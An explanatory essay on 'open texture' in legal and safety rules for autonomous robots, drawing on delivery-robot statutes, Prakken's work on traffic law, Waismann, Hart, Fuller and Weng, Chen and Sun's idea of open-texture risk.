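# Open texture risk in rules governing autonomous robots

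## Safety rules for robots and who applies them

The Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) requires a delivery robot on a pavement to "not unreasonably interfere with or obstruct other traffic, including pedestrians". It is usually clear whether a robot is obstructing others, as when it parks sideways across a narrow pavement or rolls along the edge of a wide one. A harder case arises when a robot stops at a dropped kerb to wait for a gap in the traffic, and a wheelchair user needs that kerb to get off the road. The robot is in the way, but it is hard to say whether it is "unreasonably" so, because it stopped for safety and will be gone in twenty seconds.

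Rules for robots rely on many words, such as "safe", "danger", "obstruct" and "stop", that have clear cases but also open texture. However carefully someone defines such a word, a case may turn up that the definition does not settle. Open-texture risk is the risk of harm or illegality when a robot must apply such a word to a situation that the people who wrote the rule, or the software applying it, did not consider.

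People mostly cope with the same words, but robots are in a different position because they are autonomous. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". By the glossary's definition, a robot needs only "a degree" of autonomy. According to an earlier ISO draft, the degree depends on the application, and assessors can judge it by the quality of the machine's decision-making and by its independence. Delivery robots are somewhere in the middle of the range. *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) describes machines that navigate by camera, other sensors and GPS, with human supervisors stepping in only when necessary. Texas law requires a human agent of the operating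 company to have "the capability to monitor or exercise physical control" over the robot, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to operate it directly.

### Four kinds of rule

The Texas duty not to obstruct belongs to conduct law, the law governing behaviour in shared spaces, of which traffic codes are the main example. Legislators wrote most of it for people. The English offence of obstructing a highway, *Penalty for wilful obstruction* in the Highways Act 1980, applies to "a person" who "wilfully obstructs the free passage along a highway", and a robot is not a person and has no will in the ordinary sense. Texas avoids this problem by treating the company as the operator when officials assess compliance with traffic law. Florida's statute on *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024) instead gives the robot a pedestrian's rights and duties. England has not yet chosen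 an approach. An Act of 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, and Warnes (2026), in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*, quotes a pedestrian campaigner who complains that ministers tend to call the matter a legal grey area when MPs ask about the robots. Doubt about a word such as "person" or "carriage" can therefore decide which rules apply to a robot.

Product-safety law applies to a machine before it reaches the street. The central text in Europe is the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, it covers autonomous mobile machines better than the 2006 directive did. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a farm-machinery industry notice from CEMA, gives the start date as 20 January 2027. In the passage that Certifico reproduces, manufacturers must design machinery so that it puts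 nobody at risk under the conditions they foresee or under "any reasonably foreseeable misuse". The last phrase is broad, but it covers only what someone could reasonably have foreseen, and open-texture risk begins at about that limit.

Technical standards supply the detail that product-safety law leaves out. They usually specify test methods, dimensions and tolerances, which makes them much more precise than the phrase "without human intervention" in ISO's vocabulary standard. Under that phrase, it is unclear whether a supervisor who presses a "confirm" button every ten minutes is intervening.

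Developers also write their own rules, which can be the most exact of all. Google once capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph on roads in a 35 mph zone, for safety. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, describes how Californian police stopped one of these cars for driving too slowly after it gathered a long queue while doing 24 mph. State law forbids driving slowly enough to hold up "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", except where safety calls for the lower speed. Google might have argued that this exception applied, since it set the cap for safety, but in the police's view the car had broken the state's worded rule by following Google's numerical one.

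### From words to motion

Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, distinguish regulation of human behaviour from regulation of the robot's own behaviour. They argue that designers have to build compliance with the second kind into the machine. To follow a traffic code that a human driver could read, a robot needs a chain of processing that ends in a movement.

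Sensors first measure distances, brightness and speeds. Software then sorts patterns in those measurements into categories such as "pedestrian", "kerb" or "blocked lane". A rule attaches a consequence to the category, for instance that the robot must give way to a pedestrian. Finally a planner, the program that chooses path and speed, looks for a movement that complies with the rule and still gets the robot to its destination. At the dropped kerb, the sensors might detect a shape a little over a metre high, four metres away and approaching at walking pace. If the software labels it "pedestrian", the rule on giving way applies and the planner brakes or backs up, but if the software labels it "parked bicycle", the rule does not apply.

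The wording of the law first matters at the second step of this chain. Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, observed in 2017 that the design of autonomous vehicles was mainly concerned with fairly basic perception, such as where the car is, where others are heading and which surfaces are drivable. Obeying traffic law takes more than this. For example, a Dutch regulation forbids road users to cut across motorised funeral processions, so a car must be able to recognise a funeral to comply. Prakken also cites a 2014 account of Google's cars, which detected pedestrians as moving "column-shaped blurs of pixels". Such a car would avoid hitting a police officer at the roadside but would not recognise that the officer was waving at it to stop.

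Better perception fixes that failure, and perception has improved a great deal since 2014. It helps less with a word like "obstruct". Even if the delivery robot measured the pavement, the kerb and the wheelchair perfectly, those measurements would not settle whether it was unreasonably in the way, because that depends on how much delay people should tolerate from one another.

Many real machines also depart from this chain. Prakken distinguishes three ways of building a law-abiding vehicle, which differ in who applies the rule. In "regimentation", engineers guarantee in advance that the system cannot produce unwanted behaviour, so they do the legal reasoning before the vehicle is used. This works less well in more varied surroundings, because nobody can fully predict the inputs. In the reasoning approach, the vehicle carries an explicit model of the law and draws conclusions from it while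 driving. In the training approach, the vehicle learns lawful habits from many examples, without containing any explicit rule, and engineers test the result. Google's 2016 description of its own method, lots of practice in a wide range of situations, fits this approach. Somebody still has to decide which examples count as lawful, and that requires interpreting words such as "obstruct".

### Judging past conduct and choosing the next move

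Courts have dealt with "obstruct" for a long time. In England the usual starting point is a 1965 case, *Nagy v Weston*, under which what counts as obstruction depends on all the circumstances, including how long it lasts, where it occurs, what purpose it serves and whether it actually or only potentially blocks anyone. Applying this test can take a lot of work, as *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ziegler and others* (2021) shows. In September 2017 protesters against a London arms fair lay down on one side of an approach road and locked themselves to heavy boxes. Police needed about 90 minutes to remove them. A district judge acquitted the protesters in February 2018 because the prosecution had not proved that the obstruction was unreasonable. In January 2019 a higher court directed convictions. In June 2021 the UK Supreme Court restored the acquittals by a majority.

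The case depended on rights to free expression and peaceful assembly, which no delivery robot has, so it is a poor guide to how a judge would treat one. It is relevant because it shows how long courts can take to apply a rule, and how they can disagree, even when hardly anyone disputes the facts. Three levels of court took almost four years to judge an hour and a half of conduct, and they reached different conclusions. Nearly all of the prosecution's case consisted of admissions and agreed statements, but the judges disagreed about the proper test on appeal and how to weigh the facts.

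A robot has to weigh how the rules apply before it acts, in a fraction of a second. Prakken compares this task with legal reasoning by people. Both apply norms to facts to classify behaviour, and both run into conflicting rules, unclear terms and unforeseen exceptions. But earlier legal software supported a human who made the decision, while an autonomous vehicle has to determine the legal status of its own actions, and in many cases no human can check or override the outcome. The vehicle also has to assess individual actions in the immediate future. Even when lawyers look ahead, as in drafting a contract or ruling on a permit, they usually deal with classes of actions or more distant events.

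Several of the differences Prakken lists make the machine's task easier. It has no witnesses to assess, though its sensors are noisy. It does not have to justify its decisions on the spot, and if the matter later reaches a court, a log of its internal actions may be enough explanation. Most of its cases will be legally mundane, which is probably the best reason to expect such machines to behave lawfully nearly all the time. It also faces no adversary, which Prakken counts as a simplification. This is true for ordinary driving, but in a doubtful case the lack of an adversary looks more like a loss, because courts work out what a word like "unreasonable" should cover by hearing opposing parties argue, and nobody argues for the wheelchair user when the robot decides what to do at the kerb.

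People build cars to get from one place to another, not to obey the law. Prakken points out that unlawful behaviour is sometimes socially acceptable, as when a driver keeps pace with a queue of cars a few miles an hour over the limit, or crosses a forbidden line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken therefore calls the behaviour of autonomous systems "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed", because law is one influence alongside convention, goals and common sense, which sometimes override it. Designers of rule-guided machines still need to specify what the law requires. Their job is arguably harder than a judge's, because a judge can decide only whether conduct was lawful, while a designer must also decide when a small breach is acceptable, and that decision applies to every vehicle in the fleet.

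### Rules for manufacturers and rules for drivers

Part of the difficulty comes from a division of responsibility between manufacturers and drivers that is nearly as old as the car. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with brakes. A European directive specifies in detail how manufacturers must build them. The designer, the supplier and the carmaker must all meet those requirements, but their responsibility ends there. The driver is responsible for braking at the right moment and must drive with "due care and attention", which means braking when necessary to prevent a collision and not braking needlessly when that may cause one. The driver doesn't need to know how the brakes work.

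Rules for manufacturers tend to be precise, so engineers can act on them with little interpretation and programmers can translate them into formal code fairly easily. Rules for drivers use flexible terms that can cover unforeseen circumstances and leave room to balance one value against another, but applying them requires knowledge of the social world as well as the physical one. McLachlan and colleagues call the separation between these two kinds of rules the "semantic normative gap". The technical rules ultimately exist so that people can drive lawfully, but they do not specify how they connect to that purpose. Even if a car meets every technical requirement, it may therefore be impossible to infer that it will drive lawfully.

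The contrast is a tendency with exceptions on both sides. Rules for manufacturers use the imprecise phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Prakken finds most Dutch traffic rules quite concrete, because drivers who must coordinate with strangers at speed need to know what to expect of each other. Legislators have also moved duties from drivers to manufacturers. In 1977 Britain wrote a maximum design speed of 30 mph into the legal definition of a moped and required manufacturers to fit a device that enforced it, which made part of the law on speeding an engineering requirement.

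When software does the driving, nearly all of a driver's duties, including the flexible ones, become problems for the people who design the software. Some transfer easily, such as keeping to a posted speed limit, but others fit badly. McLachlan and colleagues mention the British advice to use all mirrors effectively, which means little for a car whose sensors face directly backwards, and the driver's duty to see that children wear seat belts, which might pass to the car or to the nearest responsible adult. British law still uses a human standard, and Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* gives the required level of safety as at least that of "careful and competent human drivers". McLachlan and colleagues judged in 2021 that a car would need a prohibitive amount of computation to reason about such standards in split-second decisions. They would have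 engineers do the legal analysis at the design stage instead.

The Texas statute on delivery robots contains both numeric limits and open-textured terms within a few paragraphs. The robot may travel at up to 10 mph in a pedestrian area. A local authority may lower that limit if it finds the speed unsafe, but not below 7 mph. At night the robot's lights must be visible from 1 to 500 feet. An engineer can copy these figures into a specification. The statute gives no figure for "unreasonably interfere with or obstruct", so someone at the company has to decide how many seconds the robot may stand at a kerb, how much width it must leave free, and for whom, and then express this as numbers or training examples.

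Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest how much such a choice could miss. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that several robots belonging to the company Coco blocked a pavement in Chicago. A limit on the space that any one robot may take up would not necessarily prevent that. In Philadelphia, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, aged 78, after she stood in front of a robot in protest and refused to move, according to *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that Pennsylvania classes the robots as pedestrians but requires them to give way to human pedestrians.

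Dropped kerbs have already led to a dispute in England. Warnes reports on a collision between a robot from the company Starship and Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. By Green's account, Starship claims that she moved into the robot's path. That could be true, and so could her reply that dropped kerbs are there for wheelchair users and that she cannot do without them.

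## Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

Starship and Emily Green disagree about who moved into whose path, and a good video recording could settle that. Other disputes about rules persist even when everyone accepts the facts, because the doubt is about a word. The word may be ambiguous, vague or open-textured, and a fix for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. If an operator tells a robot to wait by the bank, "bank" could mean the side of a river or a branch office. The operator can remove the doubt by specifying which.

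A word is vague when it has borderline cases in ordinary use. "Heap" and "pink" are standard examples. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves only three, which are not a heap. People agree about both ends of the series and hesitate in the middle. "Near" and "slow" are vague in the same way. A sharper rule can remove most of this doubt. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) illustrates this with the word "tall", which people could agree to apply to any man who measures at least 1.835 metres, even though the figure is arbitrary.

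Open texture is the permanent possibility of a case that a word's definition does not settle. It is harder to spot, because a word that has it may look exact. In Shapiro and Roberts's formal definition, a word P that applies to things, such as "cat" or "vehicle", has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor any fact about the world determines whether P applies to *a*. The object only has to be possible, so a word can have open texture even if nobody has ever hesitated over whether it applies.

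The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whose dictionary entry Shapiro and Roberts quote, illustrates open texture with the word "mother". For most of history the woman who carried a child had also produced the egg, so nobody had to ask which made her its mother. Today one woman can produce the egg, another can carry the child and a third can bring it up. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word is not adapted to deciding the question. This is not vagueness, since the three women are easy to tell apart and no gradual series connects them. Nor was it ambiguity at first, because speakers had never had separate meanings to choose between, though they may acquire them later. Shapiro and Roberts say that people can decide such a case one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these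 settles the case, but some open texture can remain.

### Waismann's argument

The idea of open texture comes from Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to hold philosophy to scientific standards. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) describes how Waismann, at a symposium on verifiability on 14 July 1945, attacked the principle, popular in the Circle, that a statement has meaning only if people can test it by observation. He called his idea *Porosität der Begriffe*, "the porosity of concepts". William Kneale, another speaker there, suggested "open texture" as the English name.

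The argument starts from how people define words for things in the world. They limit a word in the directions that matter to them at the time. For example, they define gold so that they can tell it from other metals and from alloys. This meets their needs, so they do not limit the word in every other direction.

Waismann's next premise is that nobody can foresee all the conditions in which a word may have to apply. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, traces this to the incompleteness of descriptions, since there is always more to say about a real object. A triangle, by contrast, is fully specified once someone has given the lengths of its sides and the sizes of its angles, so Waismann held that mathematical concepts have a closed texture. He concluded that no definition of an empirical term is complete. It follows that nobody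 can conclusively verify a statement containing such a term, which is the conclusion he needed against the Circle's principle.

His best-known example is the statement "There is a cat next door". Someone can check it by going next door, looking at the animal, stroking it and making it purr. But suppose the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. It is then unclear whether the observer has found a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Examining the animal more closely would not help, because the observer may already know everything about it. People formed the word "cat" in a world where cats stay small and dead cats stay dead, so their use of the word does not determine what to call this creature.

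Waismann agreed that such things as a sample of gold giving off a new kind of radiation do not happen, but answered that they might, and that this is enough. His argument therefore shows that unsettled cases are possible, but not how often they arise. A word could have open texture even if no unsettled case arose for a thousand years.

The argument's step from "unforeseen" to "unsettled" also needs more support. A ban on vehicles over ten tonnes can clearly apply to a lorry whose design nobody had imagined when the ban was introduced. General words settle unforeseen cases all the time, which is much of the reason for using them. Shapiro and Roberts explain part of how doubt arises. Many words rest on assumptions about what goes together, for instance that the woman who bears a child also produced the egg, and the doubt appears when such an assumption fails. They do not claim that every instance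 of open texture works like this.

Another objection concerns Waismann's choice of gold. Many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, hold that words such as "gold" pick out a natural kind, a class whose limits nature sets and science discovers. On this view chemists, who now define gold by its atomic number, can find out whether a strange sample is gold, and speakers do not have to decide. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while botanists group them with oranges. Even if the objection succeeds for gold, it hardly applies to words like "obstruct" or "vehicle", since no science is going to discover what counts as obstruction.

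The most important part of Waismann's account for anyone who writes rules is his claim that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts explain that when a word is vague, people know where the doubt lies and can draw a line there, whereas with open texture they do not know where the doubt will come from.

Suppose that a company replaces the instruction "do not drive near people" with "stay at least one metre from any person's body". This removes the borderline cases of "near". The robot then meets a man wearing a powered frame that supports his arms and moves with them. If the company measures from the frame, the robot is too close, but if it measures from his skin, the robot may pass. Stating the distance to the nearest millimetre would not help, because the doubt is now about what counts as his "body". The company can add a clause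 about powered frames, and probably should, but the clause will contain other words whose application can be unclear. As Ogleznev puts it, people can remedy one piece of vagueness after another, but the possibility of more remains.

A sharper definition is therefore useful for the borderline cases it settles, but it provides no assurance about cases its drafters never considered. For those, it is more useful to ask what happens when the definition gives no answer. Waismann did not think this made language defective. He thought a concept was good enough if it did the job people devised it for, and that they could revise it when events required. He drew the comparison with law himself. In a passage quoted in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991), he called a closed system of laws that could resolve every imaginable conflict a "Utopian fantasy" and said that people usually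 notice the gaps in a legal system only when particular events expose them.

### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea into law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A rule needs a core because people could not use general words to tell one another what to do unless they agreed on some cases. It also has a penumbra because nature and human invention keep producing things that share only some features of the standard case.

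Nobody can resolve a penumbral case by deduction. If a toy car is a vehicle, it follows that the rule excludes it, but somebody must first decide whether a toy car is a vehicle. Hart stressed that neither the facts nor the conventions of language determine that decision. Lawyers call this freedom discretion. Whoever exercises it must take responsibility for the practical results, and Hart thought a sensible decision would be based on the rule's social aims.

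Hart contrasted this with a judge who decides mechanically whether an aeroplane is a "vehicle" under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The question arose in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), and *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) says that Hart almost certainly took the whole example from that case. Hart's judge thinks of a car, picks out some of its features and treats them as the test for a vehicle in every context: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person and it can propel itself. By that test an electric toy car is a vehicle, while a bicycle and an aeroplane are not. The reasoning is logically valid, but the judge was wrong to choose the features without considering what the rule was for. A programmer who writes a fixed test for "vehicle" also has to choose features, and has to do so before any case comes up.

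The term "open texture" appears in *The Concept of Law* (1961), with an endnote crediting Waismann, but not in Hart's 1958 article. Hart wrote in the book that all rules have a "fringe of vagueness or 'open texture'". This treats vagueness and open texture as the same thing, though Waismann had carefully separated them. Hart's penumbra therefore contains both ordinary borderline cases and cases that are doubtful because the people who wrote the rule never thought about them.

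Hart also argued in the book that people should not want a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance. When lawmakers ban vehicles from a park, they are thinking of ordinary traffic and have decided that peace in the park matters more than driving there. They have not decided whether it also matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car. When someone brings such a car, the person applying the rule weighs these interests for the first time and so settles part of what "vehicle" means in the rule. Bix notes that Hart writes throughout about what "we" intended and what "we" decide, as if the same people made the rule and applied it. In most legal systems they are different people, and people disagree about how much freedom those applying the rule should have. Delivery robots add a third party, the company engineer who turns a word like "unreasonably" into numbers.

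### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore and object that the rule forbids vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra.

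A working truck is as clear an example of a vehicle as any, but using the rule to keep the memorial out seems strange. Fuller meant this to undermine Hart's account of easy cases. As Schauer explains, Fuller presumably had little objection to Hart's account of the penumbra. He was attacking the idea that ordinary language alone fixes the core. In Fuller's view, a noisy car is an easy case because it falls under the rule whether one assumes the purpose is to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians. People reach the answer without consciously thinking about the purpose, so they imagine that the word alone settled the case.

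Fuller's other example is a statute that makes sleeping in a railway station an offence, punishable by a five-dollar fine. At three in the morning, the police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep upright while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. By the wording, the passenger is guilty and the man with the pillow is not. Lawmakers who wanted to stop people using the station as a bedroom would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

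Neither example shows open texture in the sense used here, because the wording settles both cases. The truck is clearly a truck, and the passenger is clearly asleep. The problem is that the result does not match the rule's purpose, the good that the rule is meant to secure. In the case of the giant cat, the wording gives no answer. Open texture calls for a decision about what the word should cover, while a mismatch between wording and purpose calls for an exception, or for somebody with the authority to depart from the wording. A mismatch may also be harder for a machine to detect. A robot that cannot classify an object may at least register its own uncertainty, but a robot guarding Fuller's park could identify the truck with complete confidence and still do the wrong thing.

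Fuller would probably have resisted this separation. He thought judges interpret whole sentences and paragraphs in light of their aims, and that it is a mistake to ask what "vehicle" means apart from the rule's purpose. If he was right, the truck may not be a "vehicle" for this rule at all, and the case becomes a question of meaning again. Bix offers a way to keep the two apart by distinguishing what words mean from what a speaker tried to convey with them. On this view, the lawmakers' words covered the truck even if the lawmakers never meant to ban memorials.

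Consulting a rule's purpose does not remove all doubt either, since a purpose can be as incomplete as a definition. Both aims that Fuller suggests for the park rule, preserving quiet and preventing injury, support excluding noisy cars. But a silent electric cart could injure someone without disturbing the quiet, and the lawmakers may never have chosen between the two aims.

### Disputes about the idea

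Legal scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann were describing the same thing. Bix argues that they had different kinds of unforeseen case in mind. Waismann wrote about giant cats and discoveries that nobody can yet imagine, while Hart's lawmakers were thinking about cars and could easily have thought of roller skates if reminded. Bix connects the two by imagining a drafter who spends hours listing everything in a park that might count as a vehicle. The longer the list, the more the remaining cases would resemble Waismann's. Bix also concludes that Hart did not prove from the nature of language that judges must have discretion. On this reading, Hart was mainly arguing on policy grounds that a system that tried to abolish discretion would be rigid and serve people badly.

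Hart did not accept this. In a 1991 letter to Bix, which Thornton quotes, he insisted that he had meant a feature of any language that uses general terms to classify things. Thornton still holds that Hart was writing about ordinary vagueness in law, partly because the 1961 book gives reasons against fully detailed rules "apart from" the limits of language. The letter gives this reading some support, because in it Hart explains open texture as a matter of "borderline cases". Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, takes the opposite view, that Hart and Waismann described one phenomenon at different points on a scale. One of Waismann's examples was "intelligent", a word that can be hard to apply even in ordinary cases.

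Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, considers the distinction useless for law. He argues that actual vagueness is so common there that lawyers need not worry about possible vagueness. This is reasonable advice for a court, which can wait for a case to arise and then decide it. It is less reasonable for people who have to write a rule in advance, because they can use the distinction to judge how much further drafting can achieve. For example, a longer list would have covered Hart's roller skates but not Waismann's cat.

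A defeasible rule is one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) argues that some rules in some legal systems are defeasible and have an open texture beyond that of their language, while others do not. He rejects the claim, which he attributes to Hart and others, that law has this additional open texture by its nature and that legal rules are therefore always defeasible. One system might let a judge exempt the memorial truck on the spot, while another might require the judge to exclude it until lawmakers amended the rule. That requirement would be unfortunate, but the system would still be a legal one.

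If Schauer is right, the designers of a system of rules can choose whether it allows exceptions that nobody listed beforehand. His argument does not affect the open texture of the rules' words, which designers cannot remove by a similar choice. Even a judge with no power to make exceptions would have to decide whether an electric toy car was a vehicle.

In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami criticises Waismann's account and traces the idea, including one of the key examples, back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Waismann had worked closely with Wittgenstein and had seen his unpublished writings. A chair vanishes and reappears in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, much as a friend does in Waismann's paper. Ben-Yami argues that Wittgenstein's version has several advantages, partly because Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge.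 The cat example shows how easily the two merge. It begins with someone checking whether an animal is really there, which is a question of evidence, and ends with a creature that no amount of evidence would classify, which is a question of meaning.

Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think people draw the boundaries of a word only by defining it, when they can also do so by pointing to samples, as a paint shop does with a colour chart. Finally, Ben-Yami rejects both Waismann's description of open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness" and his understanding of vagueness as fluctuation in the way people use a word. The "mother" example gives some support to this objection. When the three roles were split between different women, people had to choose between clearly distinct candidates, and no boundary was blurred. Ogleznev defends Waismann's phrase by arguing that the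 possibility of vagueness is not a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of an error is not a kind of error. This answers the charge that Waismann confused open texture with vagueness, but it does not explain why the doubt should always take the form of vagueness. Defining open texture as the possibility of an unsettled case of any kind avoids this difficulty.

### Typical and untypical members

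Psychologists reached the distinction between core and penumbra through experiments. On the classical view, which scholars attribute to Aristotle, a category has a set of features that all its members and only its members share, so each thing is either in the category or not. In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested how people sort things, and the results did not fit this view. People rated some members of a category as better examples than others. They found a car a more typical vehicle than a skateboard, and they treated skis and surfboards as borderline vehicles. Typicality also affected how quickly people responded and how well they learned and remembered. Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, holds that people organise many categories around their best examples and judge other things by their similarity to them, so membership comes in degrees.

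Zeifert argues that Hart anticipated prototype theory. Hart's standard instance corresponds to the prototype and his penumbra to the outer members of the category, and he too rejected lists of necessary and sufficient features. The ideas are also linked historically, since the linguist Charles Fillmore, an early supporter of prototype theory, found it already present in Waismann's open texture. The theory also supports part of Fuller's case. The best example of a category changes with circumstances, so the best example of a vehicle in 1975 could not have been the best example in 1875. Fuller made a similar point about a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The obvious offender is a tramp sprawled across a bench, though nobody would choose him to illustrate sleep in general.

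However, an untypical member of a category can still clearly belong to it. Zeifert's example is the penguin, which is an untypical bird but fully a bird. Similarly, someone lying in the road is a less typical pedestrian than someone walking on the pavement, but a robot that treated the person lying down as only partly a pedestrian would be making a dangerous mistake. Zeifert also argues that, because some categories with untypical members have sharp boundaries, Hart went too far in saying that every rule has open texture, if he meant that every rule has blurred edges. Zeifert finds Hart's claim uncontroversial if "open texture" is used in Waismann's sense.

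Prototype theory does not remove open texture either. To measure how similar something is to a standard case, somebody must choose which features to compare and how much weight to give each. Waismann's giant cat has the right shape and purrs, but it is the wrong size, so its similarity score would depend on the weight given to size. Nobody had a reason to settle that weight while all cats were small. Anyone who tries to express safety as a number must make a similar choice of features and weights.

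### One robot rule, four problems

A hotel whose robot brings guests towels and other items might give it the rule "do not enter occupied rooms". This rule can cause all four problems described above. The hotel could now add a clause for the open-texture case in the table, because somebody has thought of it, but it could not write one for a case nobody has imagined.

| Problem | Situation | What is in doubt | Repair |
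|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A guest has checked in but is out at breakfast. | Whether "occupied" means "let to a guest" or "with someone inside". | The hotel states which meaning it intends. |
| Vagueness | A guest is leaning in the doorway, half in the room and half in the corridor. | How far inside a person has to be. | The hotel draws a line, such as any part of the body past the door frame. |
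| Open texture | A guest is in another city but sees, speaks and moves around in the room through a remote-controlled machine. | Whether someone can occupy a room without being there in body, which the hotel never considered. | Somebody decides this case, and other unforeseen cases remain possible. |
| Wording against purpose | A guest has collapsed in the room, and the robot is at the door with a defibrillator. | Nothing about the word. The room is occupied, but obeying the rule would harm the guest it is meant to protect. | The hotel writes an exception or gives a person authority to override the rule. |

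## What open-texture risk is, and the argument that robots face it

Hart assumed that a person would read the park rule and decide whether it covered the toy car. In *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots*, presented at a conference on AI and law at Stanford in June 2007, Weng, Chen and Sun (2007) considered what happens when a robot has to apply such rules instead. They started by contrasting industrial robots with the more autonomous machines they expected to follow. The term "open-texture risk" comes from their work.

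An industrial robot usually works in a fenced cell, which makes its safety rule easy to write. The robot may move while the gate is shut and must stop when the gate opens. A switch on the gate detects whether it is open or shut, so nobody has to decide what "safe" means while the robot is running. Weng and colleagues expected that within two decades robots would be working among people, in complex places that nobody had arranged for them, and argued that the regulations for industrial robots would then no longer be effective.

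This claim is too strong if it covers every factory rule, since an emergency stop button is as useful on a hotel robot as on a welding arm. But it is right about fences, because a robot in a fenced cell could operate without a definition of "safe" as long as the fence kept out the people it might have endangered.

The same three researchers developed the idea in a 2009 article in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. According to its abstract, which the Foresight Institute reprinted, planners in Japan and South Korea expected people and robots to live side by side by 2030. The researchers ask designers to fix the core meaning of the terms a robot uses "plus an acceptable and useful range of that core". The core of "obstruct" might be a robot parked sideways across a narrow pavement, and the range might extend to one that leaves a wheelchair user too little room to pass.

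Designers would find this hard, because they can extend the range only to cases they think of, and the passer-by and the delivery company may disagree about which range is acceptable.

Weng, Chen and Sun called their remedy "Safety Intelligence", meaning the part of a robot's intelligence that keeps its autonomous behaviour safe. They wanted to write its rules in a formal "Legal Machine Language" and doubted that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would be adequate. They also divided regulation into rules that apply before people and robots interact and rules that apply afterwards. Beforehand, engineers can test a design and assess its risks, but only for situations they can describe, so these checks miss unforeseen cases. The later rules, such as product liability, take effect only once somebody has suffered harm. Safety Intelligence would have to work between these two stages, while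 the robot is choosing what to do.

In *Networked Robots*, Weng (2011) expected robots that exchange data over the internet to get structured information about their surroundings more easily. A pedestrian crossing could transmit the state of its lights, for example, so that the robot would not have to recognise them by camera. Weng thought this might reduce open-texture risk, but that risk would move from the physical world into the virtual one. A robot that relies on a shared map goes wrong if somebody labels a kerb incorrectly or tampers with the file. Unlike a dirty camera, which misleads one robot, a bad map entry can mislead every robot that downloads it.

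### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case that robots face open-texture risk runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety rules for robots contain open-textured terms.
2. Competent readers resolve those terms differently.
3. Robots in open environments meet cases that nobody foresaw.
4. A robot must act in such cases without the resources that people use to resolve them.
5. So some harm will follow that better hardware cannot prevent.

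The first three steps apply to people almost as well as to robots. A cyclist at the park gate also has to interpret an open-textured word, and may be in a situation the council never considered. Only the fourth step gives a reason to worry about robots in particular.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the four steps before it, because a robot in an unsettled case might do something harmless by luck, or have only harmless options. The argument must also assume that in some unsettled cases one of the options would hurt somebody or turn out to be illegal, and that robots will sometimes take it. This is easy to accept for a large fleet, but the size of the risk then depends on how often such cases arise, and Waismann's argument includes no estimate of that.

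Part of the risk is that a court may later decide that a robot's conduct was unlawful, even though the law on that conduct was unsettled when the robot acted. The company could not have removed this risk by researching the law more carefully.

### Open terms in Dutch traffic law

Prakken searched Dutch traffic law for vague and open-textured terms. The law consists mainly of a statute, the Road Traffic Act 1994, and a more detailed set of regulations from 1990. Prakken found only three genuinely open provisions in the Act. Article 5 forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. The other two use terms such as "fault" and "serious bodily harm" and matter mainly after an accident.

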